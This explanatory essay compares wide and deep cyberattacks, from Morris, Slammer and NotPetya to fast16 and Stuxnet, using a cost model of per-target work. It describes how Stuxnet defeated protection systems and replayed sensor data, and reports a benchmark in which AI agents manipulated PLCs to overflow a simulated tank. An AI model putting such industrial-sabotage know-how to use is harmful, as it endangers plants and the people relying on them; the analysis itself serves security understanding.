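# Breadth and depth in cyberattacks, and whether AI could combine them

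## What breadth and depth mean, and what each costs an attacker

In June 2017 a program called NotPetya copied itself through the office networks of companies around the world and left their computers unusable. The makers of Stuxnet, a program security researchers found in 2010, built it to damage the centrifuges at one Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

Breadth is the number of separate systems or sites that one attack affects. Depth is how severe, lasting and hard to repair the effect on each target is. In the attacks discussed here, depth mostly means physical effects, such as a wrecked machine or a long stop in production. NotPetya had great breadth, and Stuxnet had great depth. Attackers have rarely achieved both at once, in large part because of the resources each requires.

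NotPetya was a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person acting each time. A worm usually carries an exploit to get into the next machine. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to gain access to a system or control over it. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) separates the routines that spread a worm from its payload, the code that does whatever else the worm's author wanted. "Payload" is also used for other attacks, where it means the part that produces the intended effect once the attacker has access.

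Stuxnet's target was operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the United States government's standard guide to the subject, describes the control loop that these systems repeat. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, and an actuator, such as a valve, pump, motor or breaker, acts on the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands actuators. Where the process could hurt people, many plants add a safety system, a separate controller that shuts the process down when it nears a dangerous state. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the ordinary controls, but according to the guide, some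 modern designs let the two communicate.

### From a computer to a tank of water

Suppose an attacker wants to make a water tank overflow. A pump fills the tank, and a sensor reports the water level to a PLC, which starts the pump when the level is low and stops it when the level is high. A separately wired float switch cuts the pump's power if the water comes near the rim.

An attacker who controls a computer in the site's office can read the email and perhaps find some drawings, but has not changed the water level. Even if they then reach the PLC and it accepts a new value from them, there may be no physical effect. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into a physical effect, gives three general reasons for this. The value may have no bearing on the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or it may be too weak to hold the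 physical condition. In the tank, the attacker may have changed a number that only feeds a display. Or they may have switched the pump on, but a moment later the PLC reads a high water level and switches it off again. Or the pump may keep running while water leaves through the outlet as fast as it comes in. If the level rises anyway, the float switch is still in place, and the attacker can't reach it because it isn't connected to any network.

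One of the set-ups in PLCBench comes close to this tank. It connected real PLCs to a simulated tank, with some protection logic in the control program. In 34 runs, an AI agent wrote to a value that the control loop actually used, and in 25 of those the water then stayed above a set mark for 30 seconds. In the other nine, the agent changed the right value but did not get that result. Krotofil and Larsen (2015) made this distinction in *What You Always Wanted and Now Can*, a conference talk on attacks against chemical plants: "breaking into the system is not the same as breaking the system". The mark was also below the level at which the protection logic stepped in, so the successful runs produced high water, not a flood, and Zhou and colleagues did not study damage to equipment.

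At this point the attacker lacks process knowledge, an understanding of how this particular plant works and which changes would harm it. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, worked through what an attack takes on a laboratory rig with two water tanks, where the goal was to flood one from the other. They call the goal simple but the knowledge it demands significant. The piping drawings showed check valves, mechanical parts that stop water from flowing the wrong way and that often do not appear in the controller's program. The program showed a software safeguard. But a copy taken from the controller, without the engineers' titles and notes, was extremely difficult to analyse alone because nothing in it showed which number stood for which valve. No single device held all the information needed. Green and colleagues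 rank matching data points to physical parts among the most time-consuming tasks, and add that people often acquire the specialised knowledge behind it by working in real plants.

An intruder in an office network can hope to go unnoticed, but a plant's staff notice when equipment malfunctions and can step in, for example by closing a valve by hand. Green and colleagues argue that unless the harm is instantaneous, the attacker also has to hide it from the operators, which requires learning what every relevant screen and alarm would normally show.

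Crude disruption requires far less knowledge of the process. An attacker who only wants to stop the pump or knock the PLC off the network can know almost nothing about the tank. The effect is usually shallower too, since staff can often restart the equipment or run it by hand. Green and colleagues note that people have described attacks on industrial systems as both easy and impossible. The difference between stopping a process and steering it into a harmful state probably explains most of that disagreement.

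### Spread, reach and severity

Accounts of large attacks often conflate how far the code spread, how many systems it affected and how badly it affected each one, though an attack can rank very high on one of these measures and very low on another.

Code Red I, a 2001 worm, infected about 360,000 machines. Weaver and colleagues compare that with an estimated ten million machines running the same Microsoft web server, but add that the worm may have infected almost every vulnerable machine reachable from the public internet. The number of infections measures spread but not severity, which was often slight for worms of that period. They found that by far the most common payload was none at all, or one that did not work. They explain the broken payloads by noting that a bug in the payload does not slow a worm's spread, whereas a bug in the spreading code usually kills the worm.

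Breadth here means the number of systems or sites that suffer an effect from an attack, which can be larger or smaller than the number infected. The Morris worm of 1988 and Slammer in 2003 had no payload, but they still did harm through the load and traffic that their copying produced. Such traffic also slows networks and machines that the worm never entered. Stuxnet infected many computers on which its physical payload did nothing, so its breadth was close to one.

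An attack on one site can also cause damage far beyond it. Stouffer and colleagues describe how losing control of one large generating unit could unbalance a power grid and black out a wide area, which would in turn affect water treatment and pipelines. This would be a deep attack on one site. The damage would be wide, but the attacker's effort depends on how many plants they have to learn, and here they would have to learn only one.

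### What each further target costs

The tank shows why depth is expensive once. For breadth, what matters is how much of that expense comes back at the next tank.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, distinguishes two kinds of attack in ordinary cybercrime. The cost of a scalable attack is almost independent of the number of users it hits, while a non-scalable, or targeted, attack takes effort for each user. When Herley presented the paper, he said of scalable attacks that "the rewards are growing linearly and the costs are growing sub-linearly", as reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. An attacker using scalable attacks therefore does best to attack everybody as often as possible.

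Herley was writing about internet users and their money. The following formula carries his distinction over to industrial plants. It is a simplification made here, with no claim to measure any real operation:

**Cost of N targets = F + N(a + k + p + t)**

F is shared development, the work an attacker does once however many targets there are. The other four terms recur with every target: *a* is the cost of gaining access, *k* of acquiring process knowledge, *p* of building or adapting the payload, and *t* of testing it. Together, *k*, *p* and *t* make up most of the target-specific engineering, which is the reconnaissance, design and testing that an attacker must repeat for each plant.

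For a worm, all four are close to zero. The exploit gains access by itself, office computers are similar enough that the attacker has no process to learn, and the payload is the same everywhere. Weaver and colleagues point out that an author can develop and test damaging code on a single machine of their own. Even F can shrink from one worm to the next. Slapper's author made that worm by putting a new exploit into the source code of an earlier one, Scalper.

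The table uses invented round numbers, measured in days of skilled work. F is the same for both kinds of attack, so that only the per-target terms differ.

| | Worm | Bespoke physical attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared development, F | 500 | 500 |
| Access, a | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Process knowledge, k | 0 | 400 |
| Payload, p | 0 | 300 |
| Testing, t | 0 | 200 |
| **Cost of 1 target** | about 500 | 1,500 |
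| **Cost of 10 targets** | about 500 | 10,500 |
| **Cost of 100 targets** | about 500 | 100,500 |
| **Cost of 100,000 targets** | 510 | 100,000,500 |

At 100,000 machines, the worm has taken its author about two and a half minutes of work per machine. Another 100,000 would add only ten days in total, so the extra work practically doesn't matter. The worm runs out of vulnerable machines long before its author runs out of money, and Code Red I seems to have roughly reached that limit. The bespoke attack, however, would take one person some 500 years for a hundred plants, at 200 working days a year, and the average never falls below 1,000 days per plant, however many plants the attacker adds.

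A single deep attack is still plausible. 1,500 days of work is seven or eight people for a year, and a government that badly wants to stop one plant can assign that many. Criminals are more constrained. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attackers who want money must expect a profit and therefore need techniques that scale. In his 2010 paper, he argues that those who put effort into each victim must find victims of well above average value, who are scarce. His argument concerns profit, so it does not apply to states. But a state must also repeat the target-specific work at every plant, with a limited number of people who understand both malware and, say, turbines.

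The formula also assumes that every attempt works. If only a share *q* of attempts succeeds, each success takes (a + k + p + t)/q days on top of the shared development. Leaving out the tests therefore does not necessarily save time. In the invented numbers, it cuts an attempt from 1,000 days to 800, but if testing would have made success certain, this saves time only when more than four in five untested attacks succeed. That rate would be hard to achieve on a process that the attacker has never touched, with operators and a safety system in the way. A failed attempt may also alert the other targets, which the formula leaves out. The worm's author can be less careful, because nothing is lost when the worm fails on one machine, and it is already attacking the next.

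The boundary between F and the other terms also isn't fixed. If a hundred plants had the same controllers, pipes and program, an attacker could study one of them and move nearly all of *k*, *p* and *t* into shared development. But real plants differ down to small details. Zhou and colleagues mention that the same pump command may be a named item on one make of PLC and a numbered memory location on another. Any differences in the plumbing would add to this variation.

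How much a new tool helps an attacker depends on how the work is split among the four terms. A tool that greatly speeds up one step may do little for breadth if other steps take most of the time. If access took no time and nothing else changed, ten plants in the example would take 9,500 days instead of 10,500, a saving of less than a tenth. If access, process knowledge and payloads all took no time while testing stayed as it was, ten plants would take 2,500 days. Cutting all four terms by nine tenths would bring ten plants down to 1,500 days, which is what one plant took before.

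Zhou and colleagues think the need for process knowledge, the largest term in the example, has already begun to fall. They argue that attackers, who once had to gather all their knowledge of a target beforehand, can now use a capable AI agent to recover part of it by trying things and watching how the process responds. Their agents did this on single controllers with simulated processes, and the experimenters restored everything after each run. A live plant can't be reset this way, and a wrong guess there may trip an alarm. Which of the four per-target costs can AI lower, and how far?

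## 1988–2024: Self-spreading malware and its limited effect on each machine

Long before AI could help them, worm writers could attack each additional machine with almost no extra effort because their targets all ran the same software. Between 1988 and 2024, wide attacks became much faster and more destructive, but they mostly left the physical equipment connected to the affected computers unharmed. The attackers' reliance on shared software also explains much of this limit.

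### How a worm grows

A worm that tries network addresses at random spreads much as an infection spreads through a crowd. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model of this to the outbreak of Code Red I. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let *K* be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the very start, when nearly all the others are still clean. Then:

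**da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)**

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics. The left side is how fast the infected share grows. On the right, a larger *a* means more copies searching for victims, which speeds up growth. The factor (1 − a) accounts for attempts on machines that are already infected, which don't spread the worm further. Growth is exponential at first, fastest when half the machines have the worm, and slow again when few uninfected machines remain.

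Slammer is a good example because researchers measured it closely. The worm attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. They also counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which is a lower bound. While *a* is small, the doubling time equals 0.693/K, so a doubling time of 8.5 seconds makes *K* about 4.9 per minute. (Moore and colleagues give 7 per minute, but that is the number of doublings in a minute, which this equation treats differently.) If the worm starts on one machine out of 75,000, the equation gives these numbers:

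| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of all vulnerable machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | about 130 | 0.2% |
| 2 minutes | about 14,400 | 19% |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | about 54,900 | 73% |
| 3 minutes | about 72,700 | 97% |

The real worm slowed down before it got that far, though it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) shows that the equation fits the early data extremely well until the curve suddenly flattens. After about three minutes, the copies were together sending more than 55 million probes a second and had filled the network connections they needed to spread further.

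The value of *K* depends on how common the vulnerable software is. Each copy of Slammer tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion. About 75,000 of those addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so a copy would hit one roughly every 14 seconds, or 4.2 times a minute, which is close to the 4.9 above. If twice as many machines had run the flawed software, each copy would have found victims twice as often, and the worm would have reached the original 75,000 sooner.

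Repairing vulnerable servers slows a worm's spread. Code Red I had a *K* of about 1.8 per hour when it broke out on 19 July 2001. Its code then made it stop spreading, and when it resumed on 1 August, *K* was only about 0.7. Staniford and his co-authors infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers by then. Those repairs slowed Code Red's return, but repairs at that pace would have been useless against Slammer, which finished spreading in minutes. Many sites that blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour were already too late to prevent infections.

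### Wide reach, slight damage

The Morris worm, which a Cornell graduate student released on 2 November 1988, reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers then on the internet. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the worm kept copying itself until it clogged the machines and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. The main losses were computer and staff time, and the worm apparently did no permanent damage.

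Code Red I infected about 60 times as many machines and arguably did less to each. According to CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, it reached more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. The only damage to them was a defaced web page on some servers. Restarting a server removed the worm, but the server could be reinfected as soon as it was back online. The worm also crashed some routers, switches and printers that it tried to infect but could not. Even so, *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, cites an estimated total cost of more than $2.6 billion, including later strains.

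Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, was larger still. According to ICANN (2010), which coordinates internet names and addresses, estimates of its size varied widely, but all were in the millions of computers. Dark Reading (2012) reports 6.5 million infected machines at the time an industry group led by Microsoft cut them off from the worm's operators. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives more than 10 million. Conficker turned these computers into a botnet, a large set of machines that one operator can command remotely, but its operators used it only for a low-yield "scareware" campaign, which tried to frighten people into buying useless security software.

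Defenders deserve part of the credit for Conficker's limited effect. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the industry group considered its biggest success to be keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet. Its biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected computers. Dark Reading reported that 1.7 million were still infected at the end of 2011.

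The people who wrote these worms could have made them more destructive. The auditors who studied the Morris worm thought that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. Nicholas Weaver said in a press release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) that a slightly larger version of Slammer could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. In the cost formula, a destructive payload would have added a little to shared development and nothing for each further machine. For most of this period, then, the effects were shallow more because of what authors wanted, or bothered to write, than because of limits on what was possible on an office computer.

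### The forecasts of 2002 and 2004

Staniford and his co-authors studied how much faster worms could spread. A worm that picks targets at random takes most of its time to make the first 10,000 or so infections, so an attacker could speed it up by collecting a list of likely victims beforehand. In their simulation, a worm with a starting list of 10,000 addresses and better coordination between copies infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. They called it a Warhol worm, after the artist's fifteen minutes of fame. They calculated that a "flash worm" with a list of practically every vulnerable machine could finish in less than 30 seconds. They also described a slow worm that would hide in ordinary traffic, such as file sharing between home users, and could arguably take over more than ten million computers without anyone noticing.

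Slammer confirmed the forecast about speed within months, using random probing and no list of targets. In 2004, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver revisited the flash worm with David Moore and found that the earlier estimate of 30 seconds was far too high. Their abstract, quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*, gives 510 milliseconds to infect 95% of one million vulnerable machines. That figure comes from a simulation, and nobody is known to have released a flash worm since.

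Moore and colleagues also concluded from Slammer that fast worms could threaten less common software. Attackers had seen little point in writing worms for software on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because random probes so rarely found one. A worm as fast as Slammer could spread through a population of that size in under an hour. The Witty worm confirmed this in March 2004, when it infected about 12,000 computers that ran one company's security products and gradually overwrote their disks. Industrial devices of any one model are also few compared with office computers, so scarcity alone would not protect them if attackers could reach them over a network.

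Spreading fast only gives a worm access to machines. In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Weaver and Paxson also considered the payload, and estimated that one worm could plausibly do $50 billion or more in damage to the United States. The calculation, which Bekker (2004) describes as crude in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, was meant only to help judge how seriously society should take the threat and how much to invest against it. Weaver and Paxson assumed that the worm would attack services that Windows computers commonly run and carry a highly destructive payload. The total covers direct economic damage, such as the work of restoring computers and the time employees can't use them.

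An estimate of this kind multiplies the number of infected computers by the loss on each, so its accuracy depends on both numbers. For illustration, 50 million computers at $1,000 each would give $50 billion. If the worm reached a tenth as many machines, or if companies could restore them for a tenth of the price, the total would be $5 billion. A loss of $1,000 is roughly the cost of having a technician rebuild an office computer while its user waits a day or two. Even in the worst case Weaver and Paxson could think of, the harm to each target was modest, and the total was enormous because there were so many targets.

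### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, two worms finally combined wide spread with serious damage to data. WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments attributed it to North Korean hackers. The worm used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

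Europol counted more than 200,000 WannaCry victims in about 150 countries within days. The worm would have spread further if a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not registered a web address he found in its code. Copies that could reach this address shut themselves down. Estimates of the worldwide loss run as high as $4 billion.

WannaCry disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and related services, including many that it had not infected. Staff at those trusts switched off email and other systems as a precaution, or lost access to records they shared with infected neighbouring trusts. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The emergency lasted about a week, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring systems and data afterwards.

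NotPetya followed on 27 June. The United States, Britain and other governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used, and distributed NotPetya through the program's update system. It then spread by itself inside each company's network. It used the same leaked exploit as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others. A fully patched computer could therefore still be infected through an unpatched one on the same network.

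The malware displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files, so in practice it was a wiper, a program that destroys data.

Ukraine was evidently the target, and its banks, ministries, airports and power companies suffered heavily. But foreign companies with Ukrainian offices also used M.E.Doc, and their internal networks linked those offices to others around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express all lost much of their computing within hours. The malware also hit companies in Russia itself, where the oil producer Rosneft reported an attack. According to a New Jersey court that later heard Merck's insurance case, the malware infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. It eventually reached more than 40,000.

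Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, which he said would normally take six months. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million. FedEx lost about $400 million, and Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Tom Bossert, who had been the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed an estimate of $10 billion in losses worldwide.

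That is a fifth of what Weaver and Paxson had estimated for the United States alone. NotPetya had the destructive payload of their worst case and attacked services that nearly all Windows computers ran. But it started with the customers of one Ukrainian program and spread mostly inside company networks, not across the open internet. A version that started everywhere at once might have come much closer to their figure.

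### Breadth without a worm

An attacker who controls a system that many devices accept commands from can attack them all directly, without malware that spreads between them. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the network that managed modems for KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in many customers' modems at about the same time. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

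Many of the modems could no longer connect to receive a repair, though they were not physically damaged, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. This was a deeper effect than a defaced web page or even an encrypted disk, because many customers had to wait for new hardware. The attack could affect so many modems this way because they were alike and controlled through one management system.

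The attack also affected the energy industry, probably by accident. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, because they used the same satellite service. Each turbine lost only its remote connection and continued to produce electricity in automatic mode. Enercon's technicians had to restore the connections, often by visiting the site, and took until April to reconnect nearly all the turbines.

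The fastest event of this kind was accidental and happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software runs deep in the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, some 24 times as many as Code Red I infected in 14 hours. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft, but the affected computers were concentrated in large organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals.

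CrowdStrike knew the cause of the failure almost immediately, the repair was to delete one file, and no data had been lost. Still, somebody often had to work on each computer by hand, and find its recovery key if the disk was encrypted. It took ten days for about 99% of the affected software to be running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion.

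An attacker with the same access could also have erased the disks, and would not have helped with the repairs. Recovery from a deliberate attack of that size would therefore probably take longer than ten days. But unlike the accident, an attack would require breaking into a well-defended security company and sending out an update without anyone stopping it.

### What identical machines have in common

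One payload works on thousands of computers because copies of a program are identical, and small differences in the rest of the machine seldom matter. Where the software differs, the attack can fail even on closely related systems. Code Red II, a separate worm from August 2001, used an exploit that worked correctly only on Windows 2000. Staniford and his co-authors report that it crashed machines running the older Windows NT instead of infecting them.

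A payload meant to work on every target can use only what all the targets share. Every office computer has a disk, an operating system and a network connection, so one piece of code can erase, encrypt or steal data on all of them, or flood the network with traffic. One of these computers may also display the water level in a tank, and another may send settings to a furnace, but a payload written for every Windows machine contains no code for controlling tanks or furnaces. To add it, the author would need to learn how the process works at each plant and test the code there. Stuxnet also spread through ordinary Windows computers, but its makers wrote its physical payload for one particular plant.

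Slammer, which carried no such payload, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The plant's owner had a firewall that would have blocked the worm, but it came in through a consulting company's separate connection to the corporate network, behind the firewall. It then entered the plant network through a server that lacked a security patch. Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), found that the plant's computer engineers did not know about it.

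Slammer's traffic overloaded the site's network until its computers could no longer communicate. The operators lost the safety parameter display, which shows the most important readings from the reactor, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. These losses burdened the operators, but the worm did not affect the control and protection functions, and the NRC did not consider the event significant. OODA Loop (2003), a security news service, reported that the reactor had been out of service since February 2002 and that the display had an analogue backup the worm could not affect.

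Losing that display could have mattered much more if the reactor had been running and another emergency had been under way. But any such harm would have come from unlucky timing. Slammer had no instructions for a reactor, and its author had probably never heard of Davis-Besse. The worm got into an industrial site without extra effort by its author, and it congested the network there as it did everywhere else.

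A payload can stop a physical process without being designed to target it. NotPetya did nothing to Maersk's cranes or ships, but terminal staff relied on computers to tell them where each container was and which truck should receive it. Gates closed, and trucks queued outside ports in several countries. Employees took bookings by hand and by phone, and Snabe said that they kept the drop in volume to about 20%. Merck had to stop some of its production and later borrowed doses of its Gardasil vaccine from a United States government stockpile, partly because of the shutdown. These physical disruptions cost more than most attacks on machinery have.

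Such a stoppage differs from equipment damage mainly in how the victim recovers. Maersk's technicians could install the same standard software on thousands of computers, so uniformity helped the recovery as it had helped the attack, and the cranes were ready to work as soon as the computers were. The owner of a wrecked turbine or large transformer has to repair or replace it, and the wait for a new transformer of the largest kind can be more than a year. However, an abrupt stop can also spoil a batch of medicine or let molten material harden inside a furnace, and a plant without backups may need weeks to reconstruct its control programs.

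## 2005–2010: Stuxnet and the engineering behind one physical effect

Slammer reached a nuclear plant by accident and behaved there as it did everywhere else. Less than three years later, somebody had built a worm that also spread by itself, but its payload altered only a few engineering programs, and only when people used them for one kind of calculation.

Researchers first described this worm, fast16, in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates its main components to 2005. The worm copied itself between Windows computers using weak or default administrator passwords. It could also install a driver, software that runs deep in the operating system, which changed certain programs as the computer loaded them so that they still ran but gave wrong results. The researchers searched a large collection of software from the period for code that the driver would change. Fewer than ten files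 matched two or more of the driver's 101 rules, and those files were precision tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics.

Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up by another security company, identified two of the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The payload interfered only with full-scale simulations of explosions, and only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding nuclear weapon.

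An engineer who doubted a result could repeat the calculation on a second computer, so the attackers made fast16 spread across the whole site. Symantec found that they had also designed it not to leave the target's network. The copying was meant to keep engineers at one organisation from discovering the deception, and it did not add breadth in the sense of more victims.

The rules in fast16 fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of the simulation software, so its developers probably kept up with their target's updates for years. They seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec's researchers suggest that users may have noticed something odd and gone back to the older software, but the researchers do not know how users reacted. No public evidence shows how much work fast16 spoiled.

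The origin of fast16 is also uncertain. Its name appears in a leaked National Security Agency list of other programs that the agency's hackers might come across, with an instruction to leave this one alone. This suggests that the agency knew about fast16, but it may not have written it. In *Fast16 Malware*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) describes the program as probably American and used against Iran.

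fast16 could damage equipment only indirectly, if somebody built something on the basis of a false result. The first public proof that digital commands could wreck a large machine was the Aurora test, which Idaho National Laboratory carried out in March 2007 for the US Department of Homeland Security. Researchers sent commands that put a 27-ton diesel generator out of step with the power grid while connected to it. The machine shook violently, lost parts and began to smoke. CNN broadcast a video of it that September.

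The researchers had a much easier task than a real attacker. The generator was in their own test facility, they knew how it was connected, and nobody was trying to stop them. In the cost formula, their access term was close to zero and their process knowledge term was small. The test proved that the last step of such an attack was possible, but gave little indication of how hard it would be to get that far at somebody else's plant.

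### From a contractor's laptop to a centrifuge

Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. Most researchers attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analysed the code for Symantec and concluded that it was meant to sabotage one facility, probably in Iran, by reprogramming its PLCs. Their summary still gives a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of possible targets. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, then matched the code to the plant at Natanz, partly by studying Iranian television footage of it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) describes two separate attacks. An earlier version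 of Stuxnet, uploaded to a malware-checking website in 2007, raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and a version from 2009 changed their speed.

**Entry.** The attackers could not reach the plant's controllers over the internet. According to Langner, somebody had to install the earlier version on an engineer's computer, or an engineer had to open an infected project file for the plant's Siemens controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, another Symantec analysis, found that this version infected such files on hard disks and USB drives, so it spread between computers when engineers shared them. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) reports that an investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant named a Dutch recruit as the person who brought the malware in.

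By 2009 the attackers may have lost this kind of direct access. The new version could copy itself by exploiting several flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, and it carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner thinks the attackers used it to infect contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and would eventually connect their laptops to its equipment.

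Symantec's infection records support the idea of an indirect approach. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that the company traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010. All of these infections began on ten machines, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. The attackers targeted one of the organisations twice and another three times, according to Prince's *Symantec* (2011).

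Stuxnet copied itself only over local networks and through USB drives, whereas Code Red and Slammer tried random internet addresses. Even so, it had infected more than 100,000 computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. According to Langner, the contractors took infected laptops to their other clients, whose own contractors carried the worm further, and remote connections between offices spread it abroad.

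Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. He notes that an infected controller held only the payload, without the code for spreading. Stuxnet also reported the name and address of each infected computer to its operators, so they must have expected it to reach computers outside the plant.

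**Recognition.** On nearly all of these computers, Stuxnet had nothing to sabotage. The payload took over a controller only if its configuration matched the one at Natanz. Even then, the code constantly checked conditions in the process and began the pressure attack only when a rare combination of them occurred.

**Manipulation.** Iran's centrifuges were an old design and broke often, so its engineers had built a protection system that cut off a failing centrifuge and released excess pressure while the others kept running. The attackers used this system to raise the pressure instead. Their code closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and falsified the pressure measurements so that the system would not release the gas. The pressure strained the rotors, the centrifuges' fast-spinning inner parts.

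The protection at Natanz ran on programmable controllers, unlike the float switch on the water tank, so attackers who could reprogram the controllers could get past the protection.

The 2009 attack was simpler. About once a month, it either ran the rotors too fast or slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. These changes took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

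During the pressure attack, the code replayed a recording of normal sensor values in a loop, so the operators' screens and automatic alarms showed nothing wrong. Langner found that the speed attack did not do this, although many accounts say it did. It instead suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last normal speed in the controller's memory, where any monitoring software would have read it. Langner thinks that experienced staff in the centrifuge hall could still have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

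### More than 100,000 computers and one plant

Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. According to Zetter (2011), a journalist's account of the investigation, international inspectors reviewed footage from cameras outside the centrifuge rooms and were stunned by how many machines workers were replacing. Later estimates range from 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months. The plant had about 8,700 centrifuges at the time and would normally have replaced about 800 in a year.

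These estimates count centrifuges that workers replaced, whether or not Stuxnet broke them. At the normal rate, about 200 would have needed replacing in any three months. Langner adds that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Still, Stuxnet was clearly built to break rotors, and the plant lost centrifuges unusually fast while the code was circulating, so Stuxnet probably caused much of the excess.

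Estimates of the delay differ even more. Langner puts it at two years, while Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, puts it at under three months. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she calls the attack relatively ineffective. Langner agrees that it destroyed few centrifuges for such an elaborate operation but thinks this was deliberate. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges closely enough to stop before causing a catastrophe, and the speed attack left the protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. He argues that they wanted the rotors to wear out early and the Iranian engineers to blame their own equipment. Iran was also running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had about 5,000 spares, so destroying every working machine at once might not have delayed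 the programme for longer.

Whatever the exact damage, Natanz is the only site where Stuxnet is known to have had a physical effect. The attackers needed it to spread widely because they could not tell which laptop would reach the plant. The payload was narrow because it would have worked only on that plant's equipment, and because breaking machines at a contractor's other clients would have drawn attention. Stuxnet was designed to spread widely but affect only one plant, so it is consistent with the tradeoff between breadth and depth, which the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer later explained more generally.

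To have the same effect at 100 plants, the attackers would have had to do most of the work below 100 times.

| What the attackers needed for Natanz | Part of the cost |
|---|---|
| A route through the plant's contractors, and perhaps a recruit inside | Access, a |
| Details of the plant's centrifuges, valves, sensors and controllers | Process knowledge, k |
| An understanding of how pressure and speed break a rotor | Process knowledge, k |
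| Code for each attack, and the means of hiding it | Payload, p |
| Working centrifuges to practise on | Testing, t |
| New versions as the plant or the attackers' access changed | All four again |

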